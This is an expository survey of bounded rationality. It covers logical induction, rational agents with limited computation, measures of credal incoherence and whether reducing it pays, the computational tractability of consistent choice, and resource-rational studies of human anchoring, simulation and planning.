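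The results about days before the limit are more interesting. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, and no proof covers every input. The statement that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n* is easy to write down. For large enough *n*, the reasoner gives this statement a credence near 1 by day *n*, although the program may take vastly longer to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. The reasoner's credences in the three separate outputs also eventually sum to about 1, even while it cannot tell which output is right.

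For remote digits of π, the reasoner learns to give "the digit is a 7" a credence of about one tenth. The theorem assumes that the digits look random to the reasoner, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these statements in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Walley's and Hacking's proposals lacked such a result. A reasoner that kept giving these statements a credence of 0.9 would lose an average of 80 cents a share to a trader that sold them.

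The reasoner is well calibrated only in a qualified sense. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and all the statements in a group are true if a certain remote digit is even and false if it is odd. The right credence is 50 per cent every time. But the last group makes up 90 per cent of the 1,111 statements, so by the end at least 90 per cent of them are true or at least 90 per cent are false. The reasoner then looks badly calibrated, although it made no avoidable mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its average error returns arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and that the error converges to zero if the reasoner can learn whether earlier statements were true before it assigns a probability to the next one.

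The method is not guaranteed to become certain, in the limit, of a general claim that it confirms for every number in turn. This guarantee would be attractive, but no computable method can have it and also be coherent in the limit.

### No useful deadline

The algorithm is computable, but far too slow to use. To keep a trader within its budget, it has to check every way of assigning true or false to the traded sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. For 140 independent sentences, there are again Cherniak's 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, and the algorithm has to repeat the check for many traders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

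A faster algorithm would not remove the other difficulty, which is that the guarantees give no date by which a theorem's price will be close to 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price always stays within that margin of 1. You could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is provable, you eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, because a trader could otherwise profit by selling it, so for some margin the price will be outside that margin at some point after the calculated day. But no program can decide provability for every sentence, so no program can calculate these dates.

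An algorithm can also satisfy the criterion despite giving bad credences on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its credences on day 23 are set to zero. An agent that had to bet on day 23 would get no help from those credences. Programs that converge on AIXI have the same weakness.

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities to sentences. It doesn't determine which calculation to work on or when to stop, so an agent needs some other method to answer Savage's question of whether to compute the digit.

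### From prices to choices

Adding the missing step takes more than having the agent choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to its probabilities, because the agent sees only the results of what it does. If it wrongly believes that an option has no value, it never takes that option and never sees the evidence that would correct the belief.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) addresses this with an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems, such as bets on successive remote digits. In each problem, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives the actual reward. Efficient hypotheses take the place of traders. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every problem and promises a certain reward for taking it.

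"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" defines an agent as rational if it meets two conditions. First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further short of what the hypothesis promised. Without the first condition, the agent could avoid every test by always estimating the maximum reward.

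Suppose each problem offers a choice between 30 cents for certain and a ticket that pays €1 if a new remote digit is even. An agent that always takes the 30 cents and expects 30 cents doesn't overestimate its reward. But one hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of 50 cents. When the agent tests it, the tickets pay 50 cents on average, so the agent has no grounds to reject the hypothesis. The agent has to raise its estimate to about 50 cents, and it can earn that much only by taking the tickets. Another hypothesis predicts 90 cents for the same ticket. The reward falls short of this prediction by 40 cents per test on average, so after 100 tests the total shortfall is about €40 and the agent may ignore the hypothesis most of the time.

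The tests need not take up a large share of the rounds in the long run. If the agent tests the second hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it never stops testing, but it runs only 11 tests in the first 1,024 rounds.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer construct such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to decide, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that bid too much run out of money, but small allowances let them try again occasionally. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, much less than the logical induction algorithm needs. It learns to value bets on random-looking digits at their expected reward.

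The theory also covers games in which the other players predict the agent, where assuming logical omniscience can lead to contradictions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove a version of the folk theorem for repeated games, which shows that agents meeting the theory's criterion can settle into a wide range of outcomes, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, but the criterion doesn't determine whether they will.

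Like logical induction, the theory allows any finite number of bad choices. It also requires the agent to test every hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, including dangerous ones. That is reasonable for small bets on π but not if one bad test could ruin the agent.

### Estimates from the arguments at hand

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu look for a procedure that gives a best estimate of a mathematical quantity based on the arguments found so far. By default, the procedure treats two things as independent until an argument shows that they are related. For example, it would estimate a 1 in 100 chance that two neighbouring digits far into π are both 7, and revise this if someone found a connection between neighbouring digits.

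This suits an agent with a deadline, because it concerns what to believe given the work already done rather than what to believe eventually. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a procedure for doing this should have, and found that no existing candidate had them all. They left open whether any procedure can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

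### Betting today

An agent can borrow the practice of treating a calculation as one of a series and using the frequency in that series as its credence, but no theorem in either theory applies to a single bet.

The choice of probability can matter more than a careful analysis of the time and effort that thinking takes. The agent in Lipman's example had reason to consider testing a 500-digit number because he gave it an even chance of being prime. But only about one in 1,150 numbers of that size is prime. Even if he notices that the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, which rules out the easiest cases, the chance is only about one in 460. The risky payment, 200 dollars unless the number is prime, is then worth more than 199 dollars, and a perfect test would add about 22 cents. He should take it over the sure 100 dollars without testing the number or asking anyone.

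The agent can check such credences on calculations short enough to finish. If she gives 200 statements a credence of one tenth and then works them out, about 20 should be true, give or take 4 or so. If 40 are true, she has chosen the wrong series or missed a pattern.

The choice of series also depends on who picked the question. If the person offering the 200 dollars chose the number because it is prime, the frequency of primes among all 500-digit numbers is irrelevant. Similarly, in Savage's bet, a ticket with a €12 prize looks worth buying without computing the digit, but a seller who has already computed it would offer the ticket only when the digit is not a 7. Logical induction protects a reasoner from traders with limited computation in the long run, but not in a single bet against someone who has done the calculation.

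## Deciding how much coherence to keep

Someone who gives a credence of one tenth to each possible value of a digit they haven't computed is incoherent, and so is almost anyone with more than a few opinions. Many philosophers think such an agent should still be as coherent as its limits allow. Whether they are right depends on what an agent gains by becoming a little more coherent and what it has to give up.

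### Measuring incoherence

Suppose a traveller has credence 0.6 that her flight will be late and 0.6 that it will not. By the Dutch book argument, she would pay €1.20 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that each pay €1 if that outcome occurs. Only one can pay out, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Whether or not the flight is late, one credence should have been 1 and the other 0, so her squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.

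She does better on both counts if she lowers both credences, even if she stops halfway to coherence.

| Credences | Sure loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Going halfway removes half of the sure loss and gives her three-quarters of the improvement in accuracy.

To compare agents more generally, philosophers measure how far an agent's credences *c* are from the nearest coherent ones:

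$$I_d(c) = \min\{\, d(c, c^*) : c^* \text{ is coherent} \,\}$$

The answer depends on the distance *d*. If we add up the absolute changes the traveller needs to make, we get 0.2. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) explains that this figure always equals the largest sure loss a bookie could impose if no single bet has a stake above 1. Without some limit, the bookie could make the loss as large as he liked by raising the stakes. If we add up the squares of the changes instead, we get 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

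These measures only make sense for comparing agents with opinions about the same claims. Under the absolute measure, someone with a hundred unrelated pairs of credences like the traveller's is a hundred times as incoherent as she is, and an agent with no opinions at all is perfectly coherent. One could divide the sure loss by the total amount staked, but De Bona and Staffel point out that a single credence of 0 in a logical truth would then determine an agent's whole score, however sensible her other credences were.

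### Moving in the right direction

Becoming coherent isn't an improvement in itself. Suppose the traveller has credence 0.9 that the flight will be late and 0.3 that it won't. If it is late, her squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Switching to 0.1 and 0.9 would make her coherent, so no bookie could guarantee that she loses money, but her error would be 1.62 if the flight is late.

She should instead subtract 0.1 from each credence. At 0.8 and 0.2 her error is 0.08 instead of 0.10 if the flight is late, and 1.28 instead of 1.30 if it isn't. The same method works for any credences *x* in a claim and *y* in its negation. If they add up to 1 + *s*, she should take *s*/2 from each. When the claim is true, her new error is

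$$\left(1 - x + \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2 + \left(y - \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2 = (1-x)^2 + y^2 - \tfrac{s^2}{2}$$

and the error falls by the same amount when the claim is false.

De Bona and Staffel proved that incoherent agents can always nudge their credences towards coherence in some way that is certain to make them more accurate and also reduces the sure loss (as described in Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*). Accuracy need not mean squared error here, but the measure has to satisfy some conditions. One is that a coherent agent must expect her own credences to be more accurate than any others. Another, convexity, is controversial.

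The theorem compares an agent's credences only with others along the right route. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 are closer to coherence than 0.9 and 0.3, but they aren't on the route from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2. If the flight is late, the error is 0.61 for credences of 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.10 for 0.9 and 0.3. So the theorem doesn't show that a less incoherent agent is generally better off.

Someone who wants to defend that broader claim can point out that the squared distance to coherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that any change of credences could guarantee. For the traveller with 0.6 and 0.6, both are 0.02, because her errors in the two cases average 0.52 and no pair of credences can average less than 0.50. A less incoherent agent therefore passes up less guaranteed accuracy. This doesn't establish that she is more rational, because the more incoherent agent may still have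 the more accurate credences. Similarly, turning down a free €90 is a worse mistake than turning down a free €1, but the person who turned down the €90 may still be the richer of the two.

Finding the right route can also be intractable. Suppose someone is certain of each of 140 beliefs. Her distance from coherence is zero exactly when all the beliefs can be true together, so calculating the distance would solve Cherniak's consistency problem. De Bona and Staffel want to identify which changes are good, whatever process leads to them, rather than give agents advice to follow.

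### Coherence and good decisions

Konek objects that the size of a sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In his main example, taken from earlier work, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, but so is his credence in tails. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.5 in each.

Joshua has to choose between two bets on a coin with a known chance of 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. By the known chances, the first is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6. If he decides using his credence in heads, he picks the second bet. But if he moves his credences towards 0.5 each, he switches to the first once his credence in heads passes one third. He should instead keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence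 in tails towards 0.8. With credences of 0.2 and 0.794 he would still be slightly incoherent, and a bookie could take 0.6 cents from him for every euro staked on each side. But by the known chances, he would do at least as well as someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two bets on the coin.

This is compatible with the theorem, since moving to 0.5 and 0.5 is certain to lower Joshua's squared error, from 0.68 to 0.50. But he knows enough to do better, because 0.2 and 0.8 have an expected squared error of only 0.32. De Bona and Staffel accept that an agent who discovers the source of her incoherence should fix that mistake. They think the argument for moving cautiously to the nearest coherent credences applies when she has no idea which of her credences is at fault.

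Konek's own solution is to replace sure loss with a measure of how far an agent's choices fall short of the best available, averaged over the two-option decisions she might face. By this measure too, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are certain to do better. But a single nudge is certain to improve both accuracy and guidance only if the measures used for each are similar enough, and some standard measures aren't. For example, if accuracy is measured by the "spherical" score and guidance by the logarithmic score, no nudge is certain to improve both for an agent with credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. Konek doesn't defend the assumption that the measures are similar, and he proves his result only for a single claim and its negation.

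### Learning while incoherent

Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that luck can reverse a ranking of agents by coherence. Two people, Ann and Bob, have opinions about a coin's chance of tails, θ, which is between 0 and 1. We can draw each opinion as a curve, and a coherent curve has an area of 1 beneath it. Ann's curve, 1/(1 − θ), has an infinite area, while Bob's, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), has an area of π, so Bob is closer to coherence.

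They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their own curve by the chance of the observed result. Bob's area is π/2 whichever way the coin lands. Ann's area is still infinite after tails, but after heads her curve is flat with an area of exactly 1, so she is perfectly coherent. The toss therefore determines which of them ends up more coherent. Babic thinks a judgement about who is more rational shouldn't depend on luck in this way.

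The example leaves out a step of ordinary Bayesian updating, which is to rescale the curve so that its area is 1. Without that step, even a coherent person who starts with a flat curve ends up with an area of ½ after either result. Babic omits it because rescaling would erase the incoherence he wants to compare. He adds that if people do rescale, all that matters is whether the area is finite. That conclusion is reasonable when the only fault in someone's opinions is that the area isn't 1, but many agents are incoherent because their opinions about related claims don't fit together.

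De Bona and Staffel propose another way to judge how such agents update, on which a plan for updating is good if it doesn't increase the agent's largest sure loss. Suppose the traveller has credence 0.4 that her flight will be late and she will miss her connection, 0.4 that it will be late and she will catch the connection, 0.9 that it will be late and 0.1 that it won't. The first two credences should add up to the third but fall short by 0.1, so she is open to a sure loss of 0.10. If she plans to adopt credence 0.5 in missing the connection once she learns that the flight is late, the loss stays at 0.10. If she plans to adopt 0.3, it rises to 0.23. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 adds nothing to the loss. For a coherent agent, this test gives the same answer as ordinary Bayesian updating.

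### When ideal rules mislead

Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, argues that an agent's attempt to approach the ideal by following as many of its rules as she can may backfire. It was already well known that following ideal rules for choosing acts can have disastrous results for non-ideal agents. Staffel shows that following ideal rules for forming new credences doesn't always lead to the best outcomes for them either.

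A variation on the last example, also from De Bona and Staffel's paper, shows how this can happen. The traveller's credence that the flight will be on time is now 0.2, and her other credences are the same. To find her credence in missing the connection *given* that the flight is late, the ideal rule is to divide 0.4 by 0.9, her credence that the flight will be late. This gives 0.44, and her largest sure loss is then 0.144. If she breaks the rule and adopts 0.5, the loss is only 0.10. All her credences except the 0.9 fit a probability of 0.8 that the flight will be late, so dividing by 0.9 carries the error into her new credence.

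Economists study a similar problem in the theory of the second best. When one condition for an ideal outcome fails, meeting the other conditions may make the outcome worse.

### Trading coherence for accuracy

So far we have assumed that the agent can change her credences directly. In practice she changes how she thinks, which changes her credences and preferences. In *The Accuracy-Coherence Tradeoff in Cognition* (2024), Thorstad argues that ways of thinking that make an agent more coherent often make her judgements less accurate or her decisions worse.

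In one of his cases, a buyer compares three cars, all with the automatic transmission she wants.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A car buyer could always take the cheaper car and consider safety only if the prices are equal. Her preferences would be transitive, but she would give up three stars of safety to save a dollar. A more sensible rule is to choose the safer car when the prices are within $1,000 of each other, and the cheaper car otherwise. She then prefers A to B and B to C, because those prices are close and the safer car wins. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she prefers C to A. Her decisions are generally better under this rule, even though her preferences are intransitive.

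She could avoid the circle by putting a price on safety. If a star is worth $500 to her, A is the best of the three and her preferences are transitive. This takes about a minute with three cars and two features, so the example doesn't show that she has to choose between coherence and quality. Thorstad replies to such suggestions that considering all the relevant information is often infeasible, and that there may be no quick fix without much more effort or error.

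Thorstad identifies two general causes of the tradeoff between accuracy and coherence. An agent with more heuristics is more likely to have a suitable one for each problem, but may apply different heuristics to similar problems and get conflicting answers. More complex ways of thinking let an agent decide case by case how much information to use, which can also produce conflicts. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad observes that the tradeoff would help to explain why humans are less coherent than simpler animals, which is a puzzle for anyone who equates rationality with coherence.

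There is less evidence on accuracy. Thorstad suggests improving take-the-best by stopping only when one option leads by two or more cues. The change can produce circular judgements about which city is larger, and he doesn't test whether it improves accuracy. If the required lead is large enough, the rule becomes tallying, which usually did slightly worse than take-the-best in Buckmann and Şimşek's tests. It is therefore unclear how often agents face a tradeoff between coherence and accuracy.

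The tradeoff is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which implies that for any incoherent credences the agent ends up with, some more coherent ones would be more accurate. The way of thinking that would have made her more coherent might still have led her to quite different credences, further from the truth. Anyone who still thinks she should be as coherent as possible has to explain why she should accept worse judgements and decisions for the sake of coherence.

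### Which consistent preferences are feasible

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara uses ideas from computer science to address the question. A decision-maker makes *n* choices that together give her uncertain amounts *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. For example, an investor picks assets in *n* sectors, and the amounts are her incomes from them. Some menus offer her just two complete portfolios, and others let her choose separately in each sector.

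Camara calls an agent's choices rational if they maximise expected utility for *some* continuous utility function, even if that function doesn't represent what the agent really wants. His tractability axiom requires that a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, could make these choices in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. This requirement is weak because it allows far more computation than any person could do.

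Suppose also that she treats the sectors as interchangeable, so a euro from one is as good as a euro from another. Camara proves that, if P differs from NP, her choices can be both rational and tractable only if her utility function is a sum:

$$u(x) = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \cdots + f(x_n)$$

She then behaves as if she considered each sector separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This makes choosing easy because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the incomes are correlated. With two assets in each of 100 sectors, she needs only 100 comparisons to choose among 2¹⁰⁰ portfolios.

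The restriction is severe. If she cares only about her total income, her utility can be such a sum only if she values every extra euro equally, which means she can't be averse to risk.

To see why other utility functions make the problem hard, suppose she needs €1 for rent and has no use for more, so her utility is her total income, capped at 1. We can turn a logical formula into a menu for her. Each sector represents a variable, and its two assets represent "true" and "false". Each clause of the formula, such as "*p* or not *q*", becomes an equally likely scenario in which an asset pays €1 if its value makes the clause true. Her expected utility is then the share of clauses that her choices make true. If she could always find the best portfolio quickly, she could also quickly determine whether any formula is consistent. Camara proves that the problem is NP-hard for every interchangeable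 utility function that isn't a sum.

### When some choices depend on others

A shopper can't treat goods as interchangeable, as an investor might treat sectors. Camara's example is a consumer who chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Neither item affects how useful the other is, but the usefulness of both depends on the climate where she lives. She can work out the best purchases for each possible home and then choose the home. With five homes and 100 yes-or-no purchases, that takes 500 small comparisons and one final choice among the homes. Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing.

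He proves that, without the assumption of interchangeability, rational and tractable choices always look like dynamic bracketing. To identify the utility functions that allow dynamic bracketing, he draws a point for each choice and joins two points if the utility function can't be split into one part that ignores the first choice and another that ignores the second. (His later summary, *Tractable Choice*, mistakenly joins two points when the function *can* be split this way.) The utility function is "Hadwiger separable" if the diagram is sparse enough. To test this, he merges neighbouring points to form the largest possible group in which every point is joined to every other. The size of this group may grow at most logarithmically with the number of choices. For the consumer, whose purchases are joined only to her home, the group always has two members. For a risk-averse investor who cares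 about total income, every sector is joined to every other, so the group has *n* members and the test fails.

### Doing better by being inconsistent

Suppose an agent's real goals fail this test. Camara proves that, for many such goals, no choices that are both rational and tractable can guarantee her any fixed share of the best possible payoff, however small. But if she is willing to violate the expected-utility axioms, tractable methods can guarantee her at least half of that payoff.

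The example of the investor who needs €1 for rent shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are 100 sectors and 100 equally likely scenarios. Every sector offers an asset that pays €1 in scenario 1, and sector *i* also offers one that pays €0.99 in scenario *i*. If she brackets narrowly and prefers more money to less, she picks the €1 asset in every sector. She then has €100 in scenario 1 and nothing in the other 99, for an expected utility of 0.01. With 1,000 sectors and scenarios, it would be 0.001.

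She does much better with a greedy method, going through the sectors in order and picking whichever asset adds most to her expected utility, given what she already has. After the first sector she has the rent for scenario 1, so she picks assets that pay in other scenarios and ends up with an expected utility of 0.99.

For this utility function, the greedy method always gets at least half of the best possible payoff. If she added all the assets from the best portfolio to her greedy one, each would add no more to her payoff than her own choice in that sector did when she made it, because extra income is worth less to her the more she has. The additions can therefore at most double her payoff, so the best portfolio can't be worth more than twice the greedy one.

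The greedy method also leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose there are four equally likely scenarios and two sectors. In the first sector, asset A pays €0.90 in scenarios 1 and 2, and asset B pays €0.89 in scenarios 3 and 4. In the second, asset C pays €1 in scenarios 1 and 2, and the alternative pays nothing. She picks A because it is slightly better on its own, and then C, for an expected utility of 0.50. If she had to choose only between A with C and B with C, she could easily calculate that B with C is worth 0.945 and would take it. She therefore picks A with C from a menu that also includes B with C, which she prefers, and nobody who maximises expected utility would do that.

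Camara takes this result to show that economists need other definitions of rationality. He still measures the investor's success by expected utility, so the result isn't a reason to stop caring about it. The investor gives up the consistency of her choices across menus.

### What the theorems assume

The result about interchangeable choices assumes only that P differs from NP. The result about Hadwiger separability assumes a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in which testing formulas takes exponential time even for a computer given some advice for each formula size. This stronger hypothesis is false if any of the candidate refutations that Genewein and colleagues mention is correct. The result about guaranteed payoffs assumes that no quick method solves every problem in NP, even with a moderate amount of such advice.

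One objection is that people aren't Turing machines. Camara replies that he only needs to assume that people can't quickly solve fundamentally hard problems. If somebody could make the choices he calls intractable, we could use that person to solve those problems.

Others object that the theorems are about the worst case. Camara imagines a method that takes a minute on 99 per cent of menus and a year on the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and, if it hasn't finished, settle for a worse option. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but the agent isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. His theorems therefore count against requiring *perfect* consistency, and an agent who is consistent on nearly all the menus she meets may do very well.

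The theorems also concern what happens as the number of choices grows, but ten yes-or-no choices have only 1,024 combinations, and a computer can check them all. Bracketing doesn't help with Liu's problem either, because the hard part there is interpreting the firm's report.

### When coherence is worth its cost

Coherence matters most when other people can exploit inconsistency. The traveller with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 loses nothing unless someone sells her both tickets. If correcting her credences would take €2 worth of effort, it is worthwhile only if she expects to bet more than €10 on each side. A bookmaker who offers odds to the public will soon pass that point, but someone idly wondering about her flight probably never will. (Logical induction makes a similar allowance, since it tolerates any inconsistency from which no efficient trader can profit without limit.)

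A dealer could exploit the car buyer too. If she owns car A and would pay $10 for each swap she prefers, the dealer can trade her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with the car she started with and $30 less. She can prevent this without coherent preferences by refusing to buy back a car she has already traded away, which is easier than working out exactly how much safety is worth to her.

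When nobody is trying to exploit her, an agent should compare the benefit of becoming more coherent with the benefit of using her time in other ways. If the traveller has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, making them coherent reduces her squared error from 0.52 to 0.50. Suppose she could instead check the weather, which would move her credences to 0.9 and 0.3, with the higher one in the right answer nine times out of ten. Her average squared error would fall to 0.22, although she would be just as incoherent as before.

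Some checks take so little effort that even an agent with limited computation should make them. Adding up her credences in a claim and its negation takes a second, and if the total isn't 1, she has found a mistake. For example, Joshua would notice that his credences of 0.2 and 0.2 leave 0.6 unaccounted for, and he already knows enough about the coin to see which one is wrong.

The investor's problem is harder because bracketing would easily make her choices consistent but may lose her nearly everything she could have gained. She should use the greedy method and accept some inconsistent choices, unless she expects other traders to exploit those inconsistencies and take more from her than the method earns.

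## Evidence on how people and language models ration their thinking

An agent that ignores a small inconsistency because fixing it would take too much effort may be rationing its thinking well. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, and computer scientists have begun to run similar tests on language models, whose computation is much easier to count.

### Resource-rational analysis

The psychologists' method is called resource-rational analysis, and Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set it out in five steps. A researcher first states the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, along with its ideal solution. She then lists the mental operations that people could use to approximate this solution, what each one costs in time or effort, and how much accuracy is worth. In the third step she derives the best strategy that uses only these operations:

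$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of } h] \Big)$$

where *H* is the set of strategies the person's brain can run. Fourth, she compares this strategy with what people do. If they differ, she revises her account of the problem or of the operations and their costs, and starts again. She may also stop while people still fall short of the model, provided its assumptions are realistic enough.

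The method doesn't assume that people solve this equation in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already found most of the strategies, so a person usually just has to use one.

In an experiment on risky choice, participants chose among several bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew how likely each colour was, but had to click on a grid to see what each bet would pay for each colour. A computer program derived the best way to click. When the stakes were small and one colour was much more likely than the rest, the program produced a rule that no one had described before, which is to look only at the payoffs for the most likely colour and take the first bet that pays enough. This rule combines satisficing with take-the-best. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use it on the kind of problem for which it is best. This is good evidence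 for the method, because the researchers derived the rule before they looked for it in people's behaviour.

Researchers are still extending the approach. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, apply it to reading.

### Anchoring

Someone guessing the boiling point of water on top of Mount Everest may start from 100 °C and adjust downwards, but not far enough. Psychologists call this pull towards the starting point anchoring and have usually taken it as a sign of irrationality.

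Falk Lieder and his colleagues model how people adjust an estimate as a search that stops early. As *Pause before action* describes the model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to her current estimate. She is more likely to accept the change the more probable the new value is compared with the current one. If she continued for long enough, her starting point would no longer affect her estimate. But each adjustment takes time, so at some point she should stop.

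A simplified version shows what the model predicts. Suppose a person's first guess is typically 100 units off, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. She loses 1 point for each unit of error and 4 points for the time each adjustment takes. The eighth adjustment removes 4.2 units and the ninth would remove only 3.4, so she should stop after eight, still about 17 units off on the side of her first guess. If she loses twice as many points for time, she should stop after five adjustments, about 33 units off. If she also loses twice as many points for error, she should go back to eight.

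Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, tested this prediction in two experiments. They used an estimation task in which they controlled what participants knew, and they varied the penalties for time and error separately. Participants could spend as long as they liked refining each estimate. In both experiments, participants adjusted less from their starting value when the penalty for time was higher, and more when the penalty for error was higher. This held whether they came up with the starting value themselves or the experimenters supplied it.

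The experiments show that people respond to costs in the right direction, but are weaker evidence that people make the best number of adjustments. In the example above, someone who made four adjustments when eight were best, and two when five were best, would respond in the right direction but make too few adjustments both times.

People also adjust too little for reasons unrelated to time. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants. In six of them, people were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest adjustment the task allowed. The time an adjustment takes can't explain this result, since moving six units takes no longer when the limit is eight than when it is twenty. Lewis and colleagues attribute it to a desire to avoid adjustments that seem extreme, which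 they say is at least a partial cause of anchoring. People may also be using their time sensibly, but that would then explain only part of the bias.

### Deciding from one simulation

In a mainly mathematical analysis from 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues asked how many times a person should imagine the outcome of a choice before making it. They found that, over a long series of choices, a person earns the most per unit of time by running very few of these mental simulations. Others have compared the analysis with existing experiments on choice.

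Suppose you bet on one of two teams, and the first team's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. You win 1 point if you are right. Before betting, you can imagine the match one or more times. Each imagined match takes a second, and each team is as likely to win it as to win the real one. If you bet at random, you are right half of the time. If you imagine one match and bet on its winner, you are right two-thirds of the time. Three imagined matches raise this to only 70 per cent, and an unlimited number to 75 per cent. The table shows how the points you earn per minute depend on how long it takes to place a bet.

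| Time to place a bet | No simulation | One simulation | Three simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | **15.0** | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 seconds | 3.00 | **3.64** | 3.23 |
| 60 seconds | 0.500 | 0.656 | **0.667** |

One simulation is best here whenever a bet takes between 3 and 39 times as long as a simulation. (Summarising Vul's results, Lieder and Griffiths write that a single simulation is best when acting takes *at most* three times as long as simulating. In this example, three is the ratio at which one simulation starts to beat none.)

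Someone who decides from one simulation will choose each option about as often as it would succeed. This may explain why people in the prediction experiment that Simon describes guess X about as often as it appears. The analysis also implies that people should simulate more when more is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people moved towards always choosing the better option as the prize money increased.

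The explanation is incomplete, though, because always guessing X would require no simulation. To explain why people don't do this, the theory needs another assumption, such as that they tend to treat each prediction as a new problem.

### Planning and looking

Planning is harder to study because it cannot be observed directly. In 2018, Frederick Callaway and colleagues made it visible by hiding the rewards along each possible route until the participant clicked to reveal them. Each click stood for one step of planning, which the researchers could compare with the step under the best strategy.

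Lieder and Griffiths report that people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent. People chose the same click as the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time, but other clicks were often almost as useful. The analysis also correctly predicted how people's strategies would differ between environments, and that people would settle for less as they gathered more information.

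The 86 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing what a crude rule would earn in the same task. In Callaway's earlier computer simulations of planning in a tree, the one-step rule earned 78 per cent as much as the learned policy. The tasks weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that a planner can earn a large share of the best payoff without planning especially well. We would also expect the low rate of agreement if evolution and learning had shaped the strategy because, as Lieder and Griffiths point out, there is little pressure towards the best strategy when many do almost equally well.

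People think too much in some tasks, although the anchoring and planning results might suggest that they generally think too little. In one standard perceptual task, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right. In the usual model of this judgement, a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one side minus the evidence for the other, and answers when the total reaches a threshold. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues derived the threshold that earns the most points per second. People wait for more evidence than this threshold requires before they answer.

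### Costs that fit any behaviour

The main objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher can make almost any behaviour optimal by choosing suitable costs. Suppose the person in the anchoring example stops after two adjustments instead of eight. The second adjustment gained her 16 points, and the third would have gained 12.8. A researcher who doesn't know the cost of an adjustment can set it at 14 points, which makes stopping after two optimal. Wherever she stops, the researcher can choose a cost that makes that stopping point optimal.

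In a commentary published alongside Lieder and Griffiths's article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev observes that a researcher following the article's five steps keeps trying different limits until the model fits. For example, if people give too little weight to stated probabilities, the researcher can say that they decide optimally but represent probabilities inaccurately, whether or not that is true. Rahnev thinks that claims about human rationality need models whose assumptions are all fixed in advance, and he notes that very few studies use them. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus add that the claim that people are rational within their limits becomes empty if every limit is counted, since how a brain is built constrains whatever it does. They also doubt that people trade effort against results well, and mention drunk driving, fatal selfies and parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord.

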